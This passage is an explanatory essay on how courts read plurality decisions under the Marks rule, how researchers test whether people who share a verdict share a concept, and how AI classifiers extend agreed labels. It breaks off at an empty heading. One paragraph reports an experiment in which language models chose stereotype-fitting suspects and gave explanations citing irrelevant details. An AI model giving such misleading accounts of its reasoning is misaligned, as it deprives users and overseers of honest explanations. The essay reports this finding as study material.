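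If the justices in *Tidewater* had followed Ambro's method, they would have struck down a law that five of them considered valid. If Ambro had followed the usual method, the landowner would have lost although a majority agreed with it on each issue. Kornhauser and Sager think neither method is always better, and that judges who notice the paradox should choose between them deliberately. The Third Circuit panel argued about the choice before voting.

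List shows that, for questions of fact, the method more likely to get the right answer depends on what the group's members are good at judging. Suppose that the defendant in the first table neither broke a contract nor was careless, and that each judge has a 65% chance of being right about each ground, with each judgment independent of the others. A judge rejects both grounds only if she is right about both, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, so she is more likely than not to wrongly find him liable. With three such judges, a vote on the outcome clears him 38% of the time, while separate votes on the two grounds clear him 52% of the time. As the number of judges grows, the chance of clearing him falls toward zero if they vote on the outcome and rises toward 100% if they vote on the grounds.

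The advantage reverses when people can recognize the conclusion more easily than the reasons for it. List imagines a committee of scientists who can usually tell whether there will be significant global warming but are bad at identifying which of several causes is responsible. A vote on each cause would probably reject all of them, so the committee would wrongly advise that there was no danger. Similarly, a judge may be more confident that a law is unconstitutional than about which clause it violates. List's calculations apply to courts only if legal questions have right answers that judges can find with some reliability, as Dworkin thought they do.

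### The Marks rule

Because the Supreme Court votes on outcomes, it sometimes issues a plurality decision, in which most of the justices agree on the judgment but no single rationale has the support of five. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court told lower courts to treat the position of the justices who "concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds" as the holding of such a decision.

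The defendants in *Marks* were convicted of an obscenity offense under a test that the Court announced in 1973, after they had acted. They argued that it was unfair to apply this stricter test retroactively, because *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966) had given them more protection. But *Memoirs* was a plurality decision. Under the last majority decision on the subject, *Roth v. United States* (1957), their conduct would probably have been criminal anyway, so their argument depended on *Memoirs* having changed the law.

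In *Memoirs*, the Court ruled six to three that Massachusetts could not ban the eighteenth-century erotic novel *Fanny Hill*. The six justices in the majority gave three different reasons. Justice William Brennan and two colleagues thought the government could suppress sexual material only if, among other things, it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the First Amendment never allows the government to suppress obscenity. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed it to suppress only hard-core pornography.

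Ryan Williams (2022) explains in *Plurality Decisions and Prior Precedent* why the *Marks* Court found this case easy. Whenever Brennan's test protected a book, the other rationales protected it too, so his opinion was the narrowest. The Court treated it as controlling, which meant that *Memoirs* had changed the law.

Stewart's position fits Brennan's test slightly less closely than Black's and Douglas's positions do. If a hard-core film had a little medical value, Brennan's test would have protected it, but Stewart might have let a state ban it. The majority did not need Stewart's vote, however. Black and Douglas would have protected everything, so together with Brennan's group they made five votes to protect any work that passed Brennan's test.

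### Three ways to find the narrowest ground

The rule is much harder to apply when the opinions do not fit together so neatly. Lower courts have read it in three main ways, which Williams, in *Questioning Marks*, calls the implicit consensus, fifth vote and issue-by-issue approaches.

Under the implicit consensus approach, an opinion controls only if its reasoning is a logical subset of the reasoning in the broader opinions, as Brennan's more or less was. If there is no such opinion, only the specific result binds lower courts. Justice Samuel Alito questioned the idea of a logical subset at a hearing in 2018 by describing friends choosing a movie. Four want a romantic comedy, two want a romantic comedy in French, and four want a mystery. The two who want a French film may look like a subset of those who want a romantic comedy, but the four who just want a romantic comedy may not want to see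 one in French.

The fifth vote approach makes the opinion of the justice in the middle controlling, even if no other justice agrees with it. The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* (2018) gives the example of *Freeman v. United States* (2011). The question was whether prisoners who had agreed to a particular sentence in a plea bargain could ask for a shorter one after the Sentencing Commission reduced the recommended range for their crime. Four justices thought they generally could. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought they could only if the plea agreement expressly relied on the recommended range. The other eight justices rejected her distinction, yet most federal appeals courts treated it as the law.

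One prisoner, Erik Hughes, was serving 180 months, and his agreement did not mention a range. An appeals court applied Sotomayor's opinion and ruled against him. Under the implicit consensus approach, the court could have decided the question for itself. The Supreme Court took his case to explain the *Marks* rule, but in June 2018 it decided the case on other grounds and left the rule unchanged.

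Courts that use the issue-by-issue approach count votes on each legal question separately, and some include the votes of dissenters. Including dissenters can produce a majority for a proposition even though some of the judges in that majority voted for the losing party.

*June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020) led to a dispute about all of these methods. Chief Justice Roberts voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law because the Court had struck down a nearly identical Texas law in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). The majority in the Texas case had said that courts should weigh the burdens a law places on access to abortion against its benefits, and Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues applied that test to the Louisiana law. Roberts thought that courts should ask only whether a law puts a substantial obstacle in a woman's way, without weighing its benefits. The four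 dissenters also rejected the weighing test.

Three appeals courts decided that Roberts's opinion was now the law. The Eighth Circuit pointed out that his vote had been necessary to the judgment. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Breyer's group would strike down every law Roberts would, so his results were a logical subset of theirs. The Fifth Circuit similarly treated the question about substantial obstacles as a common denominator. One of its judges had earlier counted the dissenters too, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh had done when he wrote that five members of the Court rejected the weighing test.

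The Seventh Circuit disagreed. It also looked for common ground between Roberts and Breyer, but found only that both would follow the Texas decision on essentially identical facts. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana abortion law injunction upheld after remand from SCOTUS*, Judge David Hamilton wrote that the *Marks* rule does not make everything in Roberts's opinion binding. An Indiana abortion law therefore remained blocked under a test that courts in Kentucky and Texas no longer applied. The Supreme Court never resolved the split, and *Dobbs* made it irrelevant to abortion law in 2022.

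### The domain of shared agreement

Williams proposes a different reading of *Marks*. He calls plurality decisions "a special kind of incompletely theorized agreement", but points out that the justices' agreement is rarely limited to one set of facts, because all their rationales imply the same verdict in some other cases. He thinks such a decision should bind lower courts only in those cases.

This can be written as a formula. Let r₁, …, rₖ be the rationales that were together necessary to the judgment, and let rᵢ(x) be the result that rationale rᵢ gives in case x. The decision is binding on the set

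D = {x : r₁(x) = r₂(x) = … = rₖ(x)}

and leaves lower courts some discretion in every other case. D is the domain of shared agreement. When a majority signs one opinion, k is 1 and D contains every case which that opinion decides, as with the taxation reasoning in *Learning Resources*. Each additional rationale can shrink D but can never enlarge it. The formula would work equally well if the rationales were rules that a computer had learned from examples.

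The table applies it to *Memoirs*. All three works are invented, and the government could have suppressed each of them under *Roth*.

| Work | Brennan's group | Black and Douglas | Stewart | In D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic novel with some literary value | Protected | Protected | Protected | Yes |
| Worthless erotic magazine, not hard-core | Not protected | Protected | Protected | No |
| Worthless hard-core photographs | Not protected | Protected | Not protected | No |

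After *Memoirs*, a lower court had to protect the novel, even though *Roth* would have allowed the state to ban it. *Memoirs* alone did not settle whether the state could suppress the magazine or the photographs. But *Roth* was still a majority precedent that lower courts had to follow, so the court had to let the state suppress both. In all three cases it reached the same result as it would have under Brennan's test, as *Marks* said it should. On Williams's approach, though, this is partly because of *Roth*, not because three justices had the power to make a rule for everyone.

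This difference matters in *June Medical*.

| Invented law | Breyer's group | Roberts | In D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes most clinics and has no health benefit | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| Causes a short delay and has no health benefit | Invalid | Valid | No |
| Causes a short delay and has a large health benefit | Valid | Valid | Yes |

The Sixth Circuit was right that Breyer's group would probably join Roberts whenever he would strike down a law. But they would not join him in upholding the law in the middle row. That law falls outside D, so a lower court has to turn to earlier majority decisions, and the Texas decision required it to weigh benefits. Williams concludes that the Seventh Circuit was correct. Outside the domain, the older precedent in *June Medical* was inconsistent with the supposedly narrowest opinion, unlike in *Memoirs*, where the two were consistent.

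This result is odd because five sitting justices, counting the dissenters, thought courts should not weigh benefits, so a lower court that followed Williams might strike down a law that the Supreme Court would have upheld on appeal. Williams answers that precedent consists of the reasons that contributed to a judgment, and the dissenters opposed the judgment. That is a sound account of what a court has decided, but a lawyer predicting what it will do next should count the dissenters too.

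In general, Williams holds that a plurality decision overrules a precedent only so far as a majority of the justices, all of them necessary to the judgment, agreed to overrule it. Only two justices in *Hein* wanted to overrule *Flast*, so it still binds lower courts. Those courts also have to follow the three justices who said *Flast* did not apply, because only their rationale for the judgment is compatible with it.

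Williams shows what is wrong with the fifth vote approach through a hypothetical version of *Hein*. Suppose the two justices who wanted to overrule *Flast* had made an exception for suits that Congress expressly authorized. Their opinion would then have fallen between those of colleagues who would have allowed no suits over this type of spending and dissenters who would have allowed all of them. If that middle opinion controlled, *Flast* would be overruled even though seven of the nine justices had not voted to overrule it.

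Lower courts can learn more from a case when the court reaches two verdicts in it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter joined Blackmun and Stevens to strike down a rule requiring a married woman to tell her husband before having an abortion. They joined the other four justices to uphold a waiting period. Blackmun and Stevens's rationale explains only the first ruling, and the other four justices' rationale explains only the second. Only O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter had a rationale that explains both. Williams therefore agrees with the nearly universal view that their opinion controlled.

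### Whether plurality decisions bind anyone

Some justices doubt that a decision without a majority rationale creates any precedent. The justices argued about this in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which concerned a state law that allowed non-unanimous juries to convict people of serious crimes.

The Court had apparently approved such verdicts in *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), with another strange split of votes. Justice Byron White and three colleagues doubted that the Constitution requires unanimous juries in any court. Four dissenters thought it requires them in both state and federal courts. Justice Lewis Powell alone thought it requires them in federal courts but not in state courts. Five justices therefore believed that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial, requires unanimity, and eight believed that the guarantee is the same in state and federal courts. Together, these two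 views imply that Oregon's juries had to be unanimous, but Oregon won five to four.

In *Ramos*, Justice Gorsuch, joined on this point by two others, wrote that *Apodaca* had settled only the dispute between its parties. He thought that a decision governs future cases through its reasoning, and only Powell's reasoning separated state juries from federal ones. He argued that it would be absurd for one justice "writing only for himself" to bind later majorities. Justice Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the logic of *Marks* applies however the majority is divided. Justice Kavanaugh also thought that *Apodaca* was a precedent, though he voted to overrule it.

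By Kavanaugh's count, six justices treated the result in *Apodaca* as a precedent, and a different group of six concluded that the Court should overrule it and was doing so. Gorsuch's argument that fragmented decisions do not bind future courts had only three votes, so it is not binding precedent.

Williams thinks Gorsuch was right that one justice should not be able to overturn precedent, but wrong to conclude that *Apodaca* decided nothing beyond its own facts. White's group and Powell agreed on more than the cases before them, since they would have upheld a conviction by at least ten of twelve jurors in any state court. They disagreed about federal trials, where an older line of majority decisions required unanimity. On this account, *Apodaca* bound state courts until *Ramos* and had no effect in federal ones. Gorsuch objected that this description of the result only restated Powell's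 reasoning. But Powell's theory could also have made other rights weaker against the states than against the federal government, and a court can accept Williams's account without accepting that.

Gorsuch's worry is strongest when one justice's theory becomes the rule even though no other justice accepts it, as Sotomayor's opinion in *Freeman* did. It is weaker when one justice's vote completes majorities on two separate questions. In *United States v. Booker*, five justices found the mandatory sentencing guidelines unconstitutional and five decided to make them advisory. Only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg belonged to both groups, and she wrote no opinion. Lower courts follow both parts of the decision because each had a majority.

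### The objection that lower courts get too little guidance

The main practical criticism of Williams's approach is that it leaves too many cases open. He concedes that lower courts have no binding guidance when they must choose between the rationales that supported a judgment. Courts in different parts of the country could give opposite answers for years. In Hughes's case, the government similarly argued that the implicit consensus approach would keep the Supreme Court from creating nationwide uniformity whenever the justices agreed for different reasons.

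Williams replies that the lack of guidance comes from the justices' own failure to agree. In his view, they have implicitly left the question to the lower courts, which can keep working it out as they did before the Supreme Court took the case. He adds that even outside the domain, a lower court may not adopt any rationale that would have changed the result of the plurality decision. After *June Medical*, for example, no court could use a test under which Louisiana's law would have been valid. Lower courts are left with what his abstract calls "bounded discretion".

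Saying that the justices delegated a question is a stretch when each of them tried to answer it and failed to persuade enough of the others. But the rival approaches have not produced uniformity either. Most appeals courts followed Sotomayor after *Freeman*, but a few refused, and the courts that gave controlling weight to Roberts after *June Medical* conflicted with the Seventh Circuit. If courts will disagree anyway, enforcing only what a majority accepted has a clear advantage over enforcing a rule that eight justices rejected.

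The size of the gap is also easy to misjudge. If every rationale behind a plurality decision gives the same answer in a later case, the losing side has little reason to go to court. Judges will therefore tend to see mostly questions that the decision left open.

The edge of the domain is harder to locate, because applying the formula requires working out what each rationale implies about cases its author never considered. *Tidewater* bound lower courts when a citizen of the District of Columbia sued a citizen of Virginia, since Jackson and Rutledge agreed about that. If the plaintiff had instead come from Hawaii, still a territory in 1949, Jackson's theory would seem to cover her, because Congress governs territories as well as the District. Rutledge's would cover her only if he would have read the word "state" to include a territory, and two careful judges could disagree about that after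 reading his opinion.

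## Testing whether a shared verdict rests on a shared concept

A judge's written opinion is unusually good evidence of her reasons, but careful readers can still disagree about what it implies for Hawaii. Most people who agree on a verdict don't write down their reasons. Asking them is the easiest way to find out whether they share a concept, but people sometimes make up reasons after reaching a verdict. Comparing their verdicts across well-chosen cases is harder to arrange but usually more informative.

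### Divergence and misalignment

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, separate two things that people call disagreement. In divergence, two people judge the same thing differently. In representational misalignment, they have different mental representations of it, whether or not their judgments differ. (This kind of misalignment has nothing to do with an AI having the wrong goals.)

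Divergence is a distance between judgments, such as the difference between the probabilities that two people give to the same claim. Their example is the dispute between Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. If Galileo was 95% sure that the sun is at the center of the universe and the Pope gave this a 5% chance, they diverged by 0.9. But the sun-centered and earth-centered models of the time made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Asked whether there would be an eclipse on a certain date, both men would have given nearly the same answer. A researcher who asked only questions like that would have concluded that they agreed about the solar system.

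Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking each person how similar pairs of items are and then correlating the answers. Suppose two people would both refuse permission for the dam that threatens an unstudied fish, one because she believes in obligations to species and the other because he values ecological stability. A researcher asks them how similar the dam is to a zoo closure that would end a species and to a lake drainage that would ruin a food web. Their ratings, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, might look like this.

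| Pair of cases | Believes in obligations to species | Values ecological stability |
|---|---|---|
| Dam and zoo | 9 | 2 |
| Dam and lake | 2 | 9 |
| Zoo and lake | 1 | 1 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.29, although the divergence on the dam is zero. A real study would need many more pairs, but these three suggest that the two people will disagree about the zoo.

The result depends on which beliefs the researcher measures. Oktar and colleagues imagine two people who both believe that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about whether vaccination should be mandatory, because only one trusts scientists. If a researcher measured only their beliefs about how vaccines are developed, the two would seem perfectly aligned.

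Some differences in representation also have no practical effect. What looks red to one person might look green to another, but if both find red more similar to purple than to green, they can talk about colors without trouble. For predicting later verdicts, only differences that would eventually lead to different judgments matter.

Misaligned concepts are hard to detect. One answer from each person can reveal a divergence, but Oktar and colleagues think that finding a misalignment requires at least a pattern of divergence across a range of judgments. They cite research showing that teachers are fairly good at tracking which facts their students know but much worse at noticing when a student has a different model of the subject. A child may correctly answer several questions about blood while picturing a circulatory system in which the lungs play no part.

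### The same label for different reasons

Some of the best data on agreement without shared reasons come from natural language inference, a task with no moral content. A person reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). AI researchers use collections of these judgments to train and test language models.

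Annotators often choose the same label but explain it differently, which researchers call within-label variation. For one pair of sentences about a sweatshirt and a tank top, one annotator wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and another wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. If the scene moved to Florida, only the first explanation would still support the label.

*LITEX* (2025), by Pingjun Hong, Beiduo Chen and colleagues, measures how common this is. They took 1,002 sentence pairs from the e-SNLI dataset, which has three written explanations for each pair. A trained coder sorted the explanations into eight types. Six rely on the text, for example on word meanings or on the premise not mentioning something, and two rely on knowledge of the world. For 613 pairs (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one type. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction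 and 48% for neutral.

These figures are weaker evidence about people who agree than they seem. The people who wrote the explanations had to justify labels that others had already chosen, so their answers show how many justifications a verdict can have, not why anyone reached it. The taxonomy also separates some explanations that are almost the same. For example, it classifies "tall and short are not the same" as a point about the meanings of words, but the statement that a man can't be both tall and short at once as a point about logic.

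In a follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), Hong, Chen and colleagues used two datasets whose annotators explained their labels as they chose them. VariErr covers 500 sentence pairs, each labeled by the same four people. LiveNLI has 122 pairs and many more annotators, so the researchers picked four who had 115 pairs in common. They sorted the explanations into the same eight types and calculated how often two annotators gave the same type of explanation for the same sentence pair.

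| | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs on which all four chose the same label | 44% | 22% |
| Same type of explanation, when all four chose the same label | 76% | 62% |
| Same type of explanation, when the four used all three labels | 50% | 54% |

Even when all the annotators chose the same label, two annotators gave different types of explanation about a quarter of the time in VariErr and more than a third of the time in LiveNLI. In LiveNLI, two annotators were only slightly more likely to give the same type of explanation when all four agreed on the label than when the four were as divided as possible.

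Hong and colleagues also compared the annotators in pairs. Two annotators who gave the same type of explanation usually chose the same label, but two who chose the same label were less likely to have given the same type of explanation, even after a correction for chance.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the categories. There are eight types of explanation but only three labels, and some types nearly always go with one label. For example, an annotator who says that the premise doesn't mention something will usually choose "neutral". If every type belonged to just one label, any two people who gave the same type of explanation would agree on the label, while people who agreed on the label could still have different explanations. Even so, anyone who sees only the labels will overestimate how much the annotators have in common.

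Sometimes annotators share a reason but not a verdict. In one LiveNLI item, the premise described an author who started with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis was that these hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators pointed out that the premise doesn't settle whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They seem to have understood the sentences the same way but interpreted the labels differently.

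Annotators are also consistent in how they label and explain. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to guess which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation, after removing much of the information about the sentences being labeled. The program was right 57% of the time from a single label and explanation and 96% of the time from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers comparing two people's reasoning should therefore look at many explanations from each. However, the annotators also differed in how much they wrote and how often they used words like "might", so the program may have relied on writing style as well as reasoning.

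A person's reasons can change while their verdict stays the same. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators judge each of 225 hypotheses twice, first against a photograph's caption, which served as the premise, and later against the photograph itself. The annotators explained their answer each time.

The researchers then examined 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one annotator, for the 170 hypotheses where the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photograph. In 414 pairs, both the label and the rationale changed, and in 234, both stayed the same. In 157, the annotator kept the label but changed the rationale. The remaining 45 were either unclear or cases where the annotator changed the label but kept the rationale.

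The 157 pairs are 18% of the total, but this isn't a general rate. The researchers selected the 170 hypotheses because disagreement about them had shifted, and they had built the whole dataset from captions originally labeled "neutral", which are especially sensitive to the switch to a photograph. A new rationale also doesn't necessarily mean a new concept. Someone who learns more from a photograph than from its caption has good reason to cite different evidence, even if she understands the hypothesis exactly as before.

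### Moral verdicts that people cannot explain

The annotators could give some explanation for their labels, but people making moral judgments can follow a distinction consistently without being able to say what it is.

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three possible principles with pairs of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it down and saves five people. Three other stories each change one feature of this one.

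- **Action or omission.** Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but doesn't.
- **Contact.** Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his hands.
- **Means or side effect.** Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, which is enough to save the five. The lever also happens to drop a man onto that track.

On a website, 332 volunteers used a seven-point scale to rate how permissible each act was in eighteen such pairs. On average, they judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harm through physical contact worse than harm without it, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. The difference was statistically significant in seventeen of the eighteen pairs.

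The researchers then showed people pairs of stories that those people had rated in line with one of the principles, and asked them to justify rating the two stories differently. The researchers counted an explanation as adequate if it cited any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings.

| Principle | Gave an adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
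|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Some people identified the role of physical contact and then rejected it. One wrote of being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

People explained the contact pairs almost twice as often as the means and side-effect pairs, although the average difference in ratings was about as small for both. That difference was less than half a point on the means and side-effect pairs, so some people may have rated one story slightly higher than the other for no particular reason and had nothing to explain. But after adjusting for the size of the difference, Cushman and colleagues found that the rate of explanation still differed across the three principles.

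A researcher who read only these people's explanations for the means and side-effect pairs might have decided that they shared no principle. But their ratings suggest that many of them were responding to the same feature of the stories. Stated reasons can therefore hide a shared concept as well as falsely suggest one.

The shared concept may not be moral. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between act and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and gave evidence that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these representations. Two people who both condemn Evan more than Dennis may therefore share a way of understanding what happened without sharing a moral rule about using people as means.

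### Reasons invented afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people often make moral judgments intuitively and look for reasons later. For his best-known evidence, he and two colleagues told 31 University of Virginia students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. Julie and Mark use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for condemning what the siblings did. The share of students who thought it was acceptable rose from 20% to 32%, but many of the others ran out of reasons and still said it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

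Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that these students had reasons but stopped giving them. In one of their studies, 21 of 28 students condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds when an experimenter insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen of the 21 agreed with a statement that they could not explain their judgment. But when the experimenter asked whether they could believe the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Many later said they had felt pressure to drop the subject of harm, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

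In another study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues set aside anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Of the 14 students left, who had neither reason to object, only four had condemned the siblings. The researchers interviewed these four and pointed out the inconsistency. One said he had only been describing the prevailing norm, and two revised their answers. Only one of the 53 students still met the definition of moral dumbfounding.

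McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people may endorse a reason without having based their judgment on it. Someone who already thinks that Julie and Mark did wrong will readily agree that they might have harmed their relationship. McHugh and colleagues therefore tested whether people who endorsed a reason also mentioned it without prompting and applied it consistently in other situations. Few participants did all three with reasons about harm, and under these stricter criteria the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding. They also noted that Royzman's interviewers had themselves put some social pressure on the last four students by asking them to reconsider inconsistent answers.

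Consistency is a better test than endorsement, but it can be too strict. Suppose someone condemns Julie and Mark because they risked their relationship, but doesn't mind if a brother and sister risk theirs by starting a restaurant. She may have invented her reason, or she may think that people shouldn't take such a risk merely for pleasure, and have left out "merely for pleasure" because it seemed obvious. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask about siblings who take a similar risk for some other kind of pleasure.

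The same doubt applies to annotators. Asking for an explanation together with the label, as in VariErr and LiveNLI, helps because the annotator has less time to forget her reason. But she may still choose a label quickly and only then compose an explanation for it.

Language models can give misleading explanations too. Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous stories with two suspects and asked which one was guilty. A second version of each story swapped the suspects' race and gender. The models consistently picked the suspect who fit a stereotype, but explained their choice by citing irrelevant details of the story. The researchers found this by comparing the answers to the two versions, since a reader could not have discovered it from any one explanation.

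### Cases on which rival concepts disagree

Turpin and colleagues used the same basic method as Cushman and colleagues. A researcher lists the concepts that people or models might be using, finds a case where those concepts imply different verdicts, and sees which verdict the people or models reach, rather than relying on the reasons they give. In Williams's terms, the researcher looks for cases outside the domain of shared agreement.

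The two lawyers who agreed about the juror and the reluctant perjurer are a simple example. If one had a principle about crimes in mind and the other a principle about the courts, only cases like the volunteer witness and the worker who refused to dump toxic waste would reveal the difference.

An observer can learn more from these last two cases than from cases where both principles give the same answer. Suppose that, before hearing any verdicts, the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the lawyers share a principle and a 50% chance that each holds a different one of these two. If both principles give the same answer in a case, the lawyers are as likely to agree about it with different principles as with the same one, so the probability that they share a principle would still be 50% after a thousand such cases.

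Now suppose they agree about the toxic waste. Allowing for mistakes, say that lawyers with the same principle would agree about this case 90% of the time and lawyers with different principles 10% of the time. The odds that they share a principle then rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If they also agree about the volunteer witness, and mistakes in the two cases are independent, the odds rise to 81:1, a probability of almost 99%. The percentages are invented, but agreement on two cases where different principles usually lead to different verdicts can be stronger evidence of a shared principle than agreement on any number of cases where they lead to the same verdict.

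Astronomers had the same problem when they disagreed about whether the Earth moves. The stars look the same size all year, and both sides took this to confirm their view. If the Earth stands still at the center, the stars are always equally far away. If it moves around the sun but the stars are extremely distant, its movement makes no visible difference. Venus was more useful because, in the traditional earth-centered model, it always stayed roughly between the Earth and the sun, so an observer on Earth could never see it almost fully lit. But Galileo saw a complete set of phases through his telescope.

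But the phases of Venus did not prove that the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth, and his model predicted the same phases. A test case can distinguish only between possibilities that somebody has thought of. If two lawyers agree about the toxic waste and the volunteer witness, they probably aren't split between the two principles the observer had in mind, but they could still differ in some way she hasn't considered.

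Researchers can sometimes find good test cases by computer. Oktar and colleagues cite work by Golan and colleagues on face perception that uses statistical methods to generate images for which rival models' predictions differ as much as possible. This is much harder for concepts such as harm or fairness, because a researcher first has to define each candidate version of the concept precisely enough to calculate the verdicts it implies.

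Changing the evidence can reveal a difference by accident. In one of Riedler and colleagues' examples, all five annotators thought the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" left open whether a hunter was posing with his dog. When they saw the photograph, two stayed with "neutral", two chose "contradiction" and one chose "entailment". The two who chose "contradiction" thought the man was clearly shooting, not posing. The one who chose "entailment" wrote that the man was hunting and the dog was doing what a hunting dog does. These annotators may have different ideas of what it means to pose. But Riedler and colleagues suggest that some people look at only part of a complicated picture, so the last annotator may not have thought about posing at all. Asking only whether the man is posing would help distinguish these explanations.

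People may also reject the facts of an invented case, as Royzman's students did. If two people disagree about whether an act described as harmless is wrong, a researcher needs to check that both believe it is harmless. If one of them doesn't, they may share a concept of wrongness but expect different things to happen to Julie and Mark.

Test cases also tend to be edge cases, because they separate features that usually occur together. For example, almost every act that harms someone for fun also breaks a moral norm, so separating the two takes an unusual story. Someone who hears it may have no settled view and make one up on the spot. Two people who share a concept could then disagree because the concept doesn't settle the case. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several cases for each distinction and by asking the same person again later. If her answer changes from one week to the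 next, her disagreement with someone else about that case is poor evidence that their concepts differ.

### What agreement statistics can show

Researchers usually summarize agreement with a single number. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same answer, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

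Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. When Cushman and colleagues checked the coding of their volunteers' explanations, two coders agreed 89% of the time about whether an explanation was adequate, and equally often about whether it was a failed attempt that didn't fit the person's ratings. Kappa, which makes this correction, was 0.77 for adequate explanations but only 0.32 for failed ones. Failed explanations were rare, so two coders answering at random, but usually "no", would have agreed about 84% of the time. For adequate explanations, chance agreement was only about 52%.

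Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what their labeling habits would produce by chance. It doesn't show why they agree, and its value depends on which cases the researcher includes. Suppose the two people who opposed the dam review 100 applications. Half the projects would destroy a species on which a food web depends, and the other half would do no harm. Both reviewers reject the harmful projects and approve the rest, so kappa is 1.

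Now we add ten cases on which the reviewers' reasons conflict, five like the zoo and five like the lake. Only these ten can show whether they have the same concept, and the reviewers disagree about all ten. They still agree on 100 of 110 cases, or 91%. Each has rejected half of the applications, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.82. Cushman and colleagues cite a common standard by which anything above 0.75 is excellent.

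A low kappa is just as easy to misread. Chen and colleagues report label kappas between 0.31 and 0.41 for pairs of VariErr annotators, but the annotators may still have shared a concept of what follows from a sentence. They could have disagreed because they were careless on some sentence pairs, made different assumptions about the facts, or required different amounts of certainty before choosing "entailment". Kappa gives all these disagreements the same weight and doesn't show which sentences caused them.

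A researcher can learn more from the same labels by reporting agreement separately for cases where the candidate concepts conflict. For the two reviewers, agreement would be 100% on the original applications and zero on the ten new ones. Without those ten, neither the researcher nor an AI system trained on the labels could tell from them that the reviewers' concepts differ.

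## How a learning system extends agreed labels to new cases

A court can wait until somebody brings a case that its earlier decisions left open. An AI system that screens messages or advertisements usually has to answer at once and can rely only on its training, including the labels people gave to other examples. Many different rules may fit those labels.

### Three annotators and one label

Suppose three annotators label used-car sellers' statements to customers as "deceptive" or "not deceptive". Faye labels a statement deceptive if it is false, Max if the seller meant to mislead, and Bea if it leaves the buyer with a false belief. These three features can occur in eight combinations.

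| Statement | False (Faye) | Meant to mislead (Max) | Leaves a false belief (Bea) | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful lie:** he denies a crash he knows about, and the buyer believes him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deceptive |
| **Failed lie:** he denies the crash, but the buyer has seen the repair bill | Yes | Yes | No | Deceptive |
| **Honest mistake:** he repeats a previous owner's error about the mileage, and the buyer believes him | Yes | No | Yes | Deceptive |
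| **Joke:** he says the car can fly | Yes | No | No | Not deceptive |
| **Misleading truth:** to hide an old crash, he says there have been none since he bought the car, and the buyer falls for it | No | Yes | Yes | Deceptive |
| **Failed misleading truth:** he says the same to a buyer who knows about the old crash | No | Yes | No | Not deceptive |
| **Misunderstanding:** he says the brakes are new, which is true, and the buyer assumes the tires are too | No | No | Yes | Not deceptive |
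| **Plain truth:** he states the car's age, and the buyer understands him | No | No | No | Not deceptive |

The annotators agree about successful lies and plain truths but disagree about the other six combinations. If the training data contain only those first two combinations, the annotators will agree on every item and Cohen's kappa will be 1. A developer could easily end up with such data, either because these are the first examples that come to mind or because she threw out every item the annotators disagreed about.

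### Why perfect agreement leaves 64 rules

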